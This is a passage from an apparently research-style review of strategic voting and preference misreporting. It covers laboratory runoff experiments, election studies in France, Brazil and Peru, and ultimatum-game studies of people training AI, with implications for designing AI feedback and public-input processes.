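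People apparently learned to misreport by watching results, so a designer who publishes the totals between rounds should expect more false reports in the later rounds than in the first. Keeping the totals secret might not prevent all false reports, since about a quarter of first-round votes were false in the first runoff of a series. But 11 of the 23 groups had seen the results of four plurality elections with the same candidates before that runoff, so some of those false votes may also have come from watching totals.

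### Easy and hard reasons to abandon a favourite

Under plurality, a strategic voter only has to identify the two leading candidates and vote for the one they prefer. Strategic voting is harder under the runoff rule, because a vote may matter by deciding who comes second, and its value then depends on who would win each possible second round. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, use a rule of thumb when it is moderately hard, and vote sincerely when it is too hard for them.

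The best evidence for this comes from votes in which the sincere and strategic models each gave a single choice, and the two choices differed. The next table shows how often voters in these cases made the strategic choice.

| Voter's position | Plurality | Runoff, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Near an end (0–3 or 17–20) | 392 of 439 | 32 of 43 |
| Between end and centre (4–7 or 13–16) | 79 of 147 | 17 of 91 |
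| Centre (8–12) | 28 of 56 | 7 of 13 |

Voters near the ends usually abandoned A or E, who had no chance under either rule. In the middle row, by contrast, most runoff cases came from voters at positions 7 and 13. A voter at 7 earns 19 if B wins, 17 if C wins and 13 if D wins. If C reaches the second round, C wins and the voter gets 17. If B meets D, each has an even chance of winning, so the voter can expect 16. The voter should therefore cast a compromise vote for C, even though B is the voter's favourite and has a good chance of reaching the second round. Voters did so in only 17 of 91 such decisions.

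The difficulty of the reasoning is probably only part of the explanation, because the reward differed too. Under plurality, if B is trailing and the race is between C and D, the same voter could gain 4 euros by helping C. In the runoff, the voter could gain only 1 euro by helping C into the second round, so even one who understood the runoff perfectly might still have stayed with B.

The strategic model was also harder to test in the runoff. It made a single, testable prediction for 574 of the 2,936 first-round votes, compared with 1,968 votes under plurality. For most of the remaining first-round votes, several choices were equally good, often because a single vote was unlikely to change the winner. Top three made 2,646 testable predictions, so its lead over the strategic model is partly due to being tested on a different and much larger set of votes.

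Later runoff experiments, again with 21 voters but with three or five candidates, used candidate positions that called for four kinds of reasoning. A voter might have to help a front-runner win outright, choose the better of two equally strong challengers, back the challenger more likely to beat the front-runner, or cast a pushover vote. Voters used the simpler kinds, particularly when a candidate had a serious chance of winning a majority in the first round. They seldom worked backwards from the second round, as the last two kinds require.

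Older committee experiments suggest that harder calculations don't always make voting more sincere. As Van der Straeten and colleagues recount, Herzberg and Wilson (1988) varied the number of votes in a sequence, expecting longer sequences to discourage strategic voting. Most people voted sincerely throughout, and strategic votes were most common at intermediate lengths. Eckel and Holt (1989) found that repeating a committee's vote and making its members' preferences public both encouraged strategic voting, though they saw less of it than they had expected.

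### Approval and ranking ballots

Under approval voting, a strategic voter approves every candidate they prefer to the leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. Voters' yes-or-no decisions matched this rule 87% of the time from the first election onward. The fit is good but less striking than that figure suggests, because 63% of the decisions were "no" and would have matched a prediction that nobody ever approves anyone.

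These voters hardly ever misreported. An approval ballot is insincere if it approves one candidate while rejecting another whom the voter likes better, and this happened in only 1.5% of the pairs of candidates that the team checked. The recipe never requires a false ballot, because it sets where voters draw the line between approval and rejection, and they can draw it in several places without contradicting their ranking.

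The totals can still mislead a developer who reads them as a measure of what people find acceptable. Suppose a voter at position 0 likes A best, then B, C, D and E. If C leads and D is second, the recipe is to approve A, B and C. If B leads and C is second, it is to approve only A and B. The voter's opinion of C is the same in both cases. This matters if a developer plans to train a model on every principle that more than half of participants approve, even though every ballot is sincere.

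Ballots looked most sincere under the transferable vote, with 91% of pairs in the right order. But random rankings would get half the pairs right, and each ballot contains up to ten pairs. The four groups cast 336 ballots with about 300 reversed pairs, or nearly one per ballot. The share of reversed pairs rose from 4.3% in the first election to 11.5% in the fourth. The number of tactical reversals is unknown because the team did not compute the best strategic ballot, which would have required assumptions about the full ranking each voter expected from everyone else.

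With near-sincere voting, C, the Condorcet winner, won none of the 16 transferable-vote elections. If a voter halfway between two candidates counts as half a vote for each, sincere first choices in a group of 21 give B and D 4.5 votes each and the other three candidates 4 each. When A and E drop out, their ballots pass to B and D, who then have 8.5 votes each against C's 4, so C goes out next. D won five of these elections. In an election like that, the four voters at positions 0 to 3 could have elected C by ranking C first, and each would have earned 4 euros more. Approval voting, by contrast, elected C in 19 of 24 elections.

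### Separating the rule from the behaviour

C, the Condorcet winner, won 49% of the plurality elections and 54% of the runoffs. This small difference is surprising because a runoff gives C a clear advantage. C has to come first to win under plurality, but in a runoff it only needs to come second in the first round, since it beats any opponent in the second round if people vote sincerely there.

Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012), in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections*, explained the difference by applying the runoff rule to the votes that people had cast under plurality. If C wins every second round it reaches, C would have won 71% of those elections under the runoff rule, 22 percentage points more than under plurality. On the same assumption, and with ties counted as fractions of a win, C won 58% of the actual runoffs. The change in how people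 voted therefore removed 13 of the 22 points, leaving a total gain of 9, which is not statistically significant.

The result does not depend on starting from plurality. *The Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Systems* (Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues, 2010), an earlier draft of the analysis, also reports the reverse calculation, which applies plurality to the runoff votes. In that calculation, the rule accounts for 21 points and behaviour for 12. But the behavioural effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because the four elections in a series influence one another. When each series counts as one observation, a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.11.

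The rule of thumb explains how voters weakened C in runoffs. They treated B, C and D as serious candidates, so supporters of A moved to B and supporters of E moved to D. C gained no votes from either group and came third increasingly often. Its chance of winning fell from 67% in the first runoff of a series to 48% in the fourth. Under plurality, only two candidates remained serious. If C was one of them and the moderate on one side was not, C gained votes from that end of the line.

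These voters strategically abandoned A and E but mostly did not support C to keep out the opposite moderate. If a designer calculates runoff results only for fully sincere and fully strategic voters, partly strategic voters like these may produce a result that neither calculation predicts.

### A divided majority

The second line of experiments used the divided majority from Bouton's theoretical model, in which X and Y split the majority's support and Z has the minority's. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019) tested an old expectation, associated with the political scientist Maurice Duverger, that a runoff lets people vote sincerely in the first round.

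Participants at New York University voted in groups of 12 for 60 elections. Before each election, a computer drew each person's favourite at random from known odds. In the baseline, the odds were 34% for X, 22% for Y and 44% for Z. Supporters of X or Y earned $11 if their favourite won, $8 if the other of those two won and $1 if Z won. Supporters of Z earned $11 if Z won and $1 otherwise. A computer also settled any second round using odds that everybody knew. In the baseline, X or Y had a 76% chance of beating Z.

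Supporters of X and Z nearly always voted for their favourites. Supporters of Y could vote sincerely or compromise by voting with X's supporters. The table shows how often they voted for Y.

| Version | Plurality | Runoff | Is sincere voting an equilibrium in the runoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 40% | Yes |
| Less disagreement (X 43%, Y 13%, Z 44%) | 28% | 29% | No |
| Smaller minority (X 37%, Y 24%, Z 39%) | 33% | 54% | Yes |
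| Baseline odds, but Z almost never wins a second round | Not run | 67% | Yes |

In the baseline runoff, a supporter of Y does best by voting for Y if at least 58% of the other Y supporters do so too. In the first election of the runoff sessions, 67% did. Sincere voting then declined, averaging 54% over the first ten baseline elections and 27% over the last ten. Abandoning Y was a poor choice for an individual at first, but it became a good one once enough others had done it.

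Bouton and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the pressure to unite behind one option was about as strong in a runoff as under plurality. The published version, *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2022), reports strong pressure under both rules, but in some cases stronger pressure under plurality, as the theory predicts. Hausladen, Hu and Levin (2024) reran the analysis on the original data and reproduced the main results in *Replicating “Run-off elections in the laboratory”*. The runoff raised sincere voting by about 16 points in the baseline, but this was significant only at the 10% level, and the runoff had no visible effect when there was less disagreement. The size of the baseline difference remains uncertain because the comparison rests on only six runoff groups and five plurality groups, and members of a group influence each other.

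The version in which Z almost never won a second round gives the clearest evidence of poor reasoning. A supporter of Y should then vote for Y as long as at least 18% of the others do, and even in the least sincere groups about 40% did. Yet 13% of Y's supporters voted for X in every election of the second half. Bouton and colleagues suspect that these people thought they were preventing Z from winning outright. But Z wins outright by getting seven of the 12 votes, and moving a vote from Y to X doesn't change Z's total. Such a vote can only hurt Z by making a second round less likely, which would have made little difference here because Z almost never won one.

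Individuals differed a great deal. In the second half of the baseline runoff, 24% of Y's supporters always voted for X and 8% always voted for Y. Risk aversion did not explain the difference in the 2019 analysis. Women made up 64% of the people who always voted sincerely but only 45% of participants. If that pattern held elsewhere, vote totals would reflect women's first choices more faithfully than men's. But the pattern comes from a search across several traits, so it needs a separate test.

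The choice between plurality and runoff voting made little difference to who won. In baseline simulations based on people's actual voting habits, X won 68% of elections under plurality and 65% under the runoff, Z won 32% and 33%, and Y won 0% and 2%. Welfare was therefore also similar, but 48% of the baseline runoff elections needed a second round. When Z had almost no chance in the second round, sincere voting was more common and Y won about 10% of the time.

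Earlier experiments by Morton and Rietz, which Van der Straeten and colleagues summarise, had results more favourable to the runoff. The minority's candidate won far less often in a runoff than under plurality. Voters in those experiments knew how preferences were distributed, whereas Bouton and colleagues included a risk that Z would win the second round in an upset. As in the theoretical models, the results may depend heavily on whether the same people vote in both rounds.

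### How the two lines of work fit together

In the runoff experiments, voters made opposite mistakes that can both be explained if people look mainly at the first-round standings. Voters at position 7 should have compromised, but they stayed with their favourite, B, because it was doing well. Some supporters of Y should have voted for it, but they compromised because it was in third place. Both groups gave too little weight to what would happen in the second round.

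A fixed rule of thumb cannot account for both sets of results. In a contest with three options, a "top three" rule would have everyone vote sincerely, but most of Y's supporters didn't. People probably judge which options are serious contenders by the gaps in support. B, C and D had similar support, whereas Y was well behind X and Z. Neither team tested this explanation, and it would be worth testing before anyone uses a rule of thumb to predict votes in a new process.

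The evidence is fairly consistent that voters often abandon an obviously weak favourite for a compromise, and that they do so more with practice. They much less often use tactics that require reasoning back from a later stage, such as pushover votes. The designer should therefore begin with misreports that a participant could discover by glancing at the current totals.

### How far this carries over to AI training

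Strategic voting was easier in the laboratory than it is in most AI-training processes. Participants knew how preferences were distributed, saw the full results within minutes and repeated the same vote. An RLHF rater usually doesn't learn how a comparison affected the model. Someone who votes on principles for an AI and can see running totals is in a position much closer to that of the laboratory participants.

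Group size is another difference, since one vote in 12 or 21 matters more than one in 1,000. But size may protect large processes from misreporting less than one would expect. In the fourth plurality election, the top-two rule predicted 80% of votes, and it made predictions even when the leader was so far ahead that the strategic model made none. Many people seem to abandon weak candidates out of habit, without considering whether their own vote could change the result.

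Money gives laboratory participants clear preferences, but these may differ from the preferences of real voters. Van der Straeten and colleagues observed more insincere voting than surveys usually report, and suggest that one reason may be that every participant had a definite ranking of all five candidates. Real voters may have one favourite and not care much about the rest, which leaves them little reason to compromise. The participants also had no principle at stake. Someone who believes that a model should never help with a certain request may refuse to vote for a weaker rule, even if it has a better chance of passing. The same person may also be willing to work much harder for the result than a student who stands to gain four euros.

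The ban on communication could make the laboratory results too reassuring. In countries that use the transferable vote, parties recommend complete rankings to their supporters, who don't have to work out tactics themselves. An organised group in a public vote on AI principles could likewise recommend a pushover vote or any other multi-step tactic to its members, and only one member, or a piece of software, would have to do the calculation.

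## What real runoff elections show about misreporting

In a real election nobody assigns voters their preferences, so researchers usually use a survey to find out what voters wanted. Interviewers ask people which candidate they like best, how they voted and sometimes what chance they gave each candidate. Researchers count respondents as strategic if they voted for someone other than their favourite and the favourite had little chance of winning or, in a runoff, of reaching the second round. Political scientists call this *strategic desertion*, and it is usually the same as a compromise vote.

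### What the survey measure counts

Surveys tend to find that fairly few voters desert their favourite candidate. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) cites estimates from 3% to 17% of voters. It also describes two errors that bias such estimates in opposite directions. Some respondents falsely claim to have voted for the winner, which makes them look like deserters if they preferred someone else. Others change their stated favourite to match their vote, which hides desertion.

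The desertion rate also misses strategic voters who stay with their favourite party. Blais and Gschwend (2010) point out that a strategic voter may do so partly because the party has a real chance. The rate therefore counts strategic misreports but is a poor measure of how many people vote strategically.

The choice of denominator can matter more than any of these errors. Here are two invented votes with 1,000 voters each.

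| | Plurality | Runoff, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Voters whose favourite has little chance | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, voters who could gain by helping a stronger candidate | 80 | 150 |
| Voters who desert their favourite | 48 | 90 |
| Desertion among all voters | 4.8% | 9% |
| Desertion among voters with a weak favourite | 48% | 30% |
| Desertion among voters with a reason to misreport | 60% | 60% |

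As a share of all voters, desertion is almost twice as common in the runoff. Among voters with a weak favourite, it is less common in the runoff, and among people with a reason to misreport, there is no difference. The rate among all voters shows how far the vote totals depart from people's first choices. The rate among people with a reason to misreport shows how often they act on it. This rate is the most useful for predicting behaviour in a new process, where a different number of people may have such a reason. It is also the hardest to measure, because the researcher needs to know how each person ranked the candidates and what they expected to happen.

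Researchers can also choose the wrong set of voters when calculating how common strategic voting is. *From strategic voters to strategic options* (2026) criticises research on plurality elections for concentrating on voters who face three options, because a strategically minded voter may prefer a candidate outside the leading three.

### Whether a runoff makes the first round more sincere

Aguirre Fernández (2023; journal version online December 2025), in *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?*, found that voters abandoned their preferred candidate no less often in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and may have done so more often. The study used surveys of 74,063 respondents from 51 presidential elections in 20 countries, held between 1988 and 2021. The result counts against a common argument for runoffs, that people can vote sincerely in the first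 round and strategically in the second. It resembles the laboratory finding by Bouton and colleagues that voters coordinated to a similar degree under both rules.

Countries that use runoffs differ from countries that use plurality in many other ways, which weakens the comparison. If runoffs attract more candidates, more voters will have a weak favourite, and the share of all voters who desert can rise even if no one is more willing to do so. People interviewed after the second round may also report their second vote as their first, so someone who backed a weak candidate and then a finalist would look like a deserter.

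Studies of election results suggest the opposite. Pons and Tricaud describe work by Fujiwara (2011) and Eggers (2015), who compared places above and below a population threshold at which the voting rule changes. The top two candidates generally received a larger share of the vote under plurality than under runoff or proportional rules. But the rule can also affect who runs, so a smaller share for the top two does not prove that voters were more sincere.

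Both findings could be true. A runoff might bring in more weak candidates, who together collect more sincere votes but also have more supporters desert them. The evidence does not settle whether a second round changes any one person's willingness to misreport, and a designer shouldn't count on a second round to make first-round votes sincere.

Another method compares the same electorate's votes in two rounds. Pons and Tricaud mention studies of France and Hungary, where more than two candidates can reach the second round. The researchers counted people as strategic if they voted for a candidate outside the top two in the first round and then switched to a front-runner in the second. This assumes that first-round votes are sincere, so it cannot detect anyone who had already abandoned their favorite in the first round.

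### Which strategic votes people cast

In *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters (2021) used a national survey to look for four types of strategic vote in Brazil's 2018 presidential election, which had 13 first-round candidates. One type was "weak-to-strong", in which a voter leaves a weak favourite for a stronger candidate. Another was "strong-to-weak", which includes pushover votes. They also note that supporters of a leading candidate may have reason to desert that candidate if polls suggest a second-round loss.

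Weak-to-strong votes were about as common as in surveys of single-round elections in other countries. The team found little evidence of the other types.

Brazilian voters had some of the information that multi-step tactics require. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's Haddad 43% x 41% Bolsonaro in runoff vote* (2018) reported a poll taken days before the first round. The far-right Jair Bolsonaro led the centre-left Fernando Haddad 32% to 23%, but Haddad was two points ahead in a hypothetical second round between them. A Bolsonaro supporter who believed the poll had reason to worry about the second round. However, the two-point lead was too small to be a reliable guide, and Bolsonaro did much better in the first round than the poll had suggested, leading Haddad 46% to 29% according to Axios' *Polarized Brazil votes for a strongman* (2018).

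Voters' ideology and their confidence in their own predictions of the result both strongly predicted whether they voted strategically. But confident voters can be wrong, and may then cast a false vote that does them no good. A designer who looks only for misreports that would succeed will miss these votes.

*Strategic Voting in the 2002 French Presidential Election* (Blais, 2004) found strategic votes in survey data but no evidence of pushover votes, although that election seems a likely place to find them. In the first round, the far-right candidate, Jean-Marie Le Pen, finished less than one percentage point ahead of the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, and took the second spot in the runoff. President Jacques Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82% of the vote. A Chirac supporter who voted for Le Pen in the first round would have helped give Chirac an easy opponent. Bouton and Gratton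 recount that some observers argued from anecdotal evidence that people had done this.

A survey could easily miss a small number of pushover votes. If it has 2,000 respondents, a fifth of them prefer the front-runner, and 2% of those cast a pushover vote, it will include only eight pushover voters, too few to separate from respondents who misremembered or ticked the wrong box. Even so small a share could affect a race as close as the one for second place in 2002. The surveys therefore support treating pushover votes as uncommon, but they can't show that such votes never affect a result.

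Voters can also try to help a party by withholding votes from it. Pons and Tricaud cite a study by Spenkuch (2015) of a German district where, unusually, a party could gain seats by receiving fewer votes. Spenkuch compared how voters there and in ordinary districts split their two votes, and concluded that at least 8% of those in the unusual district had not voted sincerely. The incentive resembles the one behind pushover votes, but it was simpler to act on because supporters only had to withhold a vote from the party and had no later round to consider.

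### What voters do when they learn the totals

Surveys can show that beliefs and votes go together, but voters may adjust their beliefs to fit their votes. An accident in Peru's 2026 election provides better evidence that new information changes votes. On Sunday, 12 April, voting materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima, which had about 55,000 registered voters. Voting there moved to Monday, after two polling firms had published estimates of the result and some official counts had come out. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compares these polling places with 39 that voted on time and were chosen to match them on nine characteristics, including education, age and votes in the 2021 election.

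The estimates left little doubt that Keiko Fujimori would reach the second round, but López Aliaga, Nieto, Belmont or Sánchez could plausibly have taken the other place. The table shows the two firms' estimates and the difference in support at the places that voted late. The differences are in percentage points of all registered voters, including those who did not vote.

| Candidate | Datum estimate | Ipsos estimate | Difference at late polling places |
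|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori | 16.5% | 16.6% | +0.8 |
| López Aliaga | 12.8% | 11.0% | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6% | 10.7% | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5% | 11.8% | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0% | 12.1% | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6% | 7.1% | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9% | 23.7% | −9.9 |

Most of the pattern fits strategic desertion. Candidates with little chance of coming second lost support, and three of the four main challengers gained it. The difference for Fujimori was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if voters thought she was already safe. Ricardo Belmont was the exception among the challengers, and Gallardo and colleagues suggest that news about his health and his failure to vote may have made him seem less viable.

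Jorge Nieto gained much more than Roberto Sánchez, even though Ipsos had placed Sánchez second, so closeness to second place doesn't explain the difference. The estimates had made a runoff between two right-wing candidates, Fujimori and Rafael López Aliaga, look possible. Voters in Lima who wanted to prevent it may have found Nieto, a centrist, the most acceptable alternative. Sánchez reached the second round, so if the late voters were trying to choose the challenger with the best chance, many chose wrongly.

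The study has limits as evidence of misreporting. It did not measure which voters had seen the estimates, and late voting also raised abstention by 5.8 points, perhaps because Monday was a working day and officials had announced that affected voters would not be fined for staying away. Supporters of hopeless candidates may have been especially likely to stay at home, which could explain some of the losses in the table but could not have added to Nieto's total.

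Voters moved in the same directions, though less strongly, in the elections for Congress, which had no second round. Some may have wanted to support the same party throughout. Others may have moved away from parties likely to miss the threshold for seats, which was 5% of the national vote and 5% of the chamber's seats.

Some voters may prefer to back a winner. *Casting ballots when knowing results* (Araújo and Gatto, 2022) studied Brazilian voters who knew partial results before they voted. These voters moved from losing candidates to the front-runner, even in the second round, when only two candidates remained and nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. A designer who sees people move toward the leading option after looking at the totals therefore can't assume that they are misreporting strategically. Some may have changed their minds, and others may enjoy being on the winning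 side. The second-round comparison helps separate these motives from strategy.

### Voters who stay sincere at a cost

French parliamentary and local elections show how many people keep supporting a candidate who is likely to lose. If nobody wins outright, the top two candidates advance to a second round a week later. A third candidate can join them by winning votes from more than 12.5% of registered voters. Whoever gets the most votes in the second round wins, and voters already know the first-round results, which are good evidence of each candidate's support.

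Pons and Tricaud compared districts where the third candidate narrowly passed the threshold with districts where the third candidate narrowly missed it. Passing depends on turnout as well as popularity, and a candidate can't control either precisely, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar. The supplement to the 2018 published version lists 7,257 races. Just over half were parliamentary races between 1978 and 2012, and the rest were local races in 2011 and 2015.

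According to the 2017 version, a third candidate's presence raised the share of registered voters who chose any candidate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered the share who chose one of the top two by 6.0 points. These changes imply that the third candidate received the votes of about 13.2% of registered voters, slightly more than the share needed to qualify. Some of these votes may have come from supporters of eliminated candidates, but support for third candidates evidently did not collapse when their weak position became public.

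Pons and Tricaud divide the third candidate's voters into "loyal" voters, who would have stayed at home or cast a blank or invalid ballot without that candidate on the ballot, and "switchers", who would have voted for one of the top two. They estimate that switchers made up between 45.5% and 72.7% of these voters. Suppose a right-wing candidate gets 45 votes, a left-wing candidate 40 and a candidate further to the left 15. If ten of those 15 voters are switchers who would otherwise support the left-wing candidate, their sincere votes make that candidate lose 45–40 instead of winning 50–45.

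In 19.2% of the French races studied for this purpose, the third candidate's presence led to the victory of the candidate whom switchers liked least, and the candidate who lost as a result was the Condorcet winner. The figure covers only races in which the three candidates had different political orientations, the third stood to the left or right of both others, and first-round results gave the third little chance of finishing in the top two.

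These votes left switchers worse off as a group, but one person's vote almost never changes the result in a district with tens of thousands of voters. A voter may reasonably decide that expressing a preference is worth more than a tiny chance of preventing a bad outcome. Pons and Tricaud therefore model strategic voters as following a group rule, under which people vote for their favourite only if they would strongly mind supporting their second choice. Some voters ignore the rule and always vote sincerely. Others follow it but forget that sincere voters exist, so too few of them switch. A third type takes both of the others into account, and the Condorcet winner can lose if there are too few of these voters.

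Some groups may be more willing than others to abandon their favourite and vote strategically. King's College London's *Study finds left leaning voters less likely to vote strategically* describes research by Bol, Hunter and Aguirre Fernández, who link the difference to left-wing voters' stronger emotional attachment to their favourite party. In a vote where strategic voting helps, the group more willing to do it would gain influence over the result, and the totals would understate support for its real favourites.

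French candidates can prevent such losses by withdrawing before the second round. Pons, Tricaud and Mcintyre (2019), in *Expressive voting and its costs*, recommended that similar parties agree to limit how many candidates compete. Parties made many such agreements in the 2024 parliamentary elections. The far-right National Rally and its allies led the first round with about a third of the vote. More than 200 candidates who had qualified for the second round then withdrew, most of them from the left or centre, to avoid dividing the vote against the National Rally. The party and its allies finished third in seats.

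A third candidate's withdrawal can change the result without requiring anyone to cast a false vote, but this depends on that candidate's supporters being willing to vote for someone else. *No hard feelings* (Willis and Indridason, 2025) studied rivalry between French parties within the same bloc, such as the left. Attacks on an ally before the first round may make that ally's supporters less willing to help the attacker in the second. The 2024 withdrawals required more of voters, since many had to support a candidate from outside their own bloc.

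### Where participants in AI processes get their expectations

Beliefs about which options can win are likely to influence votes on AI principles too, but participants have less information on which to base them. Voters in elections can consult polls, which one firm planned to publish daily in the last week of Brazil's 2018 campaign. Parties also tell their supporters which rivals are serious and when to compromise. People voting on principles for a model usually have neither source. An RLHF rater knows even less, since a comparison between two answers has no public list of leading candidates.

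The organiser may unintentionally supply this information. If a website shows running totals during a vote that lasts several weeks, late participants are in much the same position as Peru's Monday voters, because they know which proposals are close to passing and earlier participants did not. A difference between early and late votes could then reflect the published totals rather than any difference in what the two groups want.

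French voters' willingness to vote sincerely when a strategic vote would have served them better may carry over less well. They knew the parties on the ballot and often had long-standing loyalties to them. A participant who first read a proposed principle five minutes ago may give it up more easily. Participants may also have less reason to give a principle up. A French voter had one vote and the district had one seat, while a public input process may let people support as many principles as they like and adopt every one that passes, so they can support a principle with little support without taking a vote away from a more popular one. The incentive to desert such principles returns if each participant has only a few votes, or if the constitution has room for only a few principles.

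## What is known about people who know they are training AI

Voters misreport because they care who wins. People who train an AI may not care about the result, or even think about it, so elections can't show how many of them would misreport. The most direct evidence comes from experiments at Washington University in St. Louis. Researchers told some people that their choices would train an AI and told others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI made different choices, even though doing so cost them money.

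### The ultimatum-game experiments

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, the money is split that way. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

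Each of these five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, all of them responders, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people who thought they were training an AI proposer changed their behaviour in a way that would teach it to make fair offers.

The same team described the method in more detail a year earlier in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the team counted $1 to $3 as unfair. In the training group, a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" appeared in every round. These participants expected to meet the AI in a second session, but the team did not tell them how it would learn from their choices.

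The 2023 paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, so the effect sizes in the table are rough estimates based on its test statistics. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differ.

| Experiment and group | People in group | Extra rejection of unfair offers | Extra rejection of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: training an AI they would meet | 110 | 0.36 | No clear difference |
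| Second: training an AI they would meet | 127 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second: training an AI only others would meet | 107 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Each comparison is with a control group of just over 100 people. An effect of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person training the AI would reject more unfair offers than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 60% of the time. For the larger effects in the second experiment, this would happen about two-thirds of the time.

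Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. The team paid each person 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen. If all six amounts appeared equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost 5 cents on average. WashU describes the cost in the 2024 study as "a few bucks", which matches the sums in the game, but under the 2023 payment terms the real loss was a few cents. Responders tend to accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have weakened the effect.

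In the first 2023 experiment, people may have rejected unfair offers to earn more later. The second session paid 15% instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would have added 45 cents to the payment for a chosen round. The second experiment tested this explanation with a group who knew that only other people would meet their AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves.

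When participants came back two or three days later, they still played the same way, even after the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The first session had taken only about five minutes. To test whether people were being fair because they felt watched, the team repeated the experiment without the webcam icon and still found the effect. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since participants in a study know that researchers will see their choices.

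### Shaping the AI or expressing a norm

Suppose a responder would normally accept $2 but rejects it when the choice will train an AI. The responder may still prefer $2 to nothing but give up the money to make the AI fairer. In that case, the rejection is a strategic misreport, and a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that people would rather have nothing than $2.

The other explanation is that mentioning training changes the question people think they are answering. They consider what offers people ought to accept, rather than whether they themselves want the $2, and they answer sincerely. The AI then learns a norm that its trainers hold. RLHF raters do something similar when they judge answers by a developer's standard.

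The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

If people are acting strategically, their choices should depend on the effects of those choices. In the follow-up session, participants continued the behaviour even though they no longer had an AI to influence. This suggests a norm or a habit, though a habit can start as a deliberate plan. The results from people who trained an AI for others count against pure self-interest as the explanation, but they may still have wanted to shape the AI for others' benefit. They may also have hoped that other participants would do the same for them.

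In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers that participants would make in a later session. Accepting unfair offers was the more profitable choice because it paid immediately and could also pay later by teaching the AI to accept low offers. For example, an AI that accepts $1 out of $10 lets the proposer keep $9. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI.

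This is good evidence that most participants weren't following a selfish plan. It is weaker evidence that they acted on intuition, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted AI responders to refuse greedy proposers would also have rejected the offers.

The two explanations predict different responses to offers that a person considers just good enough. Someone expressing a norm should accept them, while someone trying to influence the AI might reject them to push it toward better offers. In the second 2023 experiment, both training groups accepted fewer $4 offers than the control group, but the first experiment found no such difference. The training groups in the second experiment may have been trying to influence the AI, or they may have applied a stricter idea of fairness. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to ask people separately what an AI ought to offer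 and compare the answers with their choices. They could also vary what they tell people about how the AI learns, since a strategic trainer should respond to that information.

Together, the results fit a sincerely held fairness norm better than selfish strategy, but they do not rule out deliberate attempts to make the AI fairer. Under either explanation, the training data are misleading if the developer wants to predict ordinary behaviour. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive unusually carefully because they are training a self-driving car. The car might then be less safe in a city where drivers often run yellow lights. If the developer instead wants to know how people think an AI should behave, choices that express a norm may be more useful than everyday behaviour.

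### Who changes their behaviour

Even people who agree to train an AI may not change their behaviour. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether to contribute training data and whether to read how the AI would use it. Most agreed to contribute, but most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

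Participants chose whether to read the explanation, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a short one, and people spent about as long reading it. A designer therefore can't assume that a longer explanation would change more people's behaviour than a shorter one.

Suppose only 10% of people read the explanation, and their rejection rate rises from 40% to 60%. The overall rate rises by only two points, to 42%, which the developer could easily overlook. But if those readers supply all the training data on one topic, the rejection rate on that topic rises by the full 20 points. Paid raters know that their work trains a model, but may know little about how. If knowledge of the process matters as much for them as it did in these experiments, strategic misreports are most likely to come from the few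 who study it.

### Raters without a settled preference

People can misreport a preference only if they have one, and raters often seem not to. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to two very similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In the PRISM dataset, about 20% of these pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The figures differ because the median gives every rater equal weight, however few pairs they scored. The 20% is therefore a better estimate of how much of the data is unstable, while the 56% better describes a typical rater.

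In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs were inconsistent, but this figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because some of the paired prompts differed in harmfulness. On the three pairs that had the same meaning in different words, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs, so it may not hold for other prompts.

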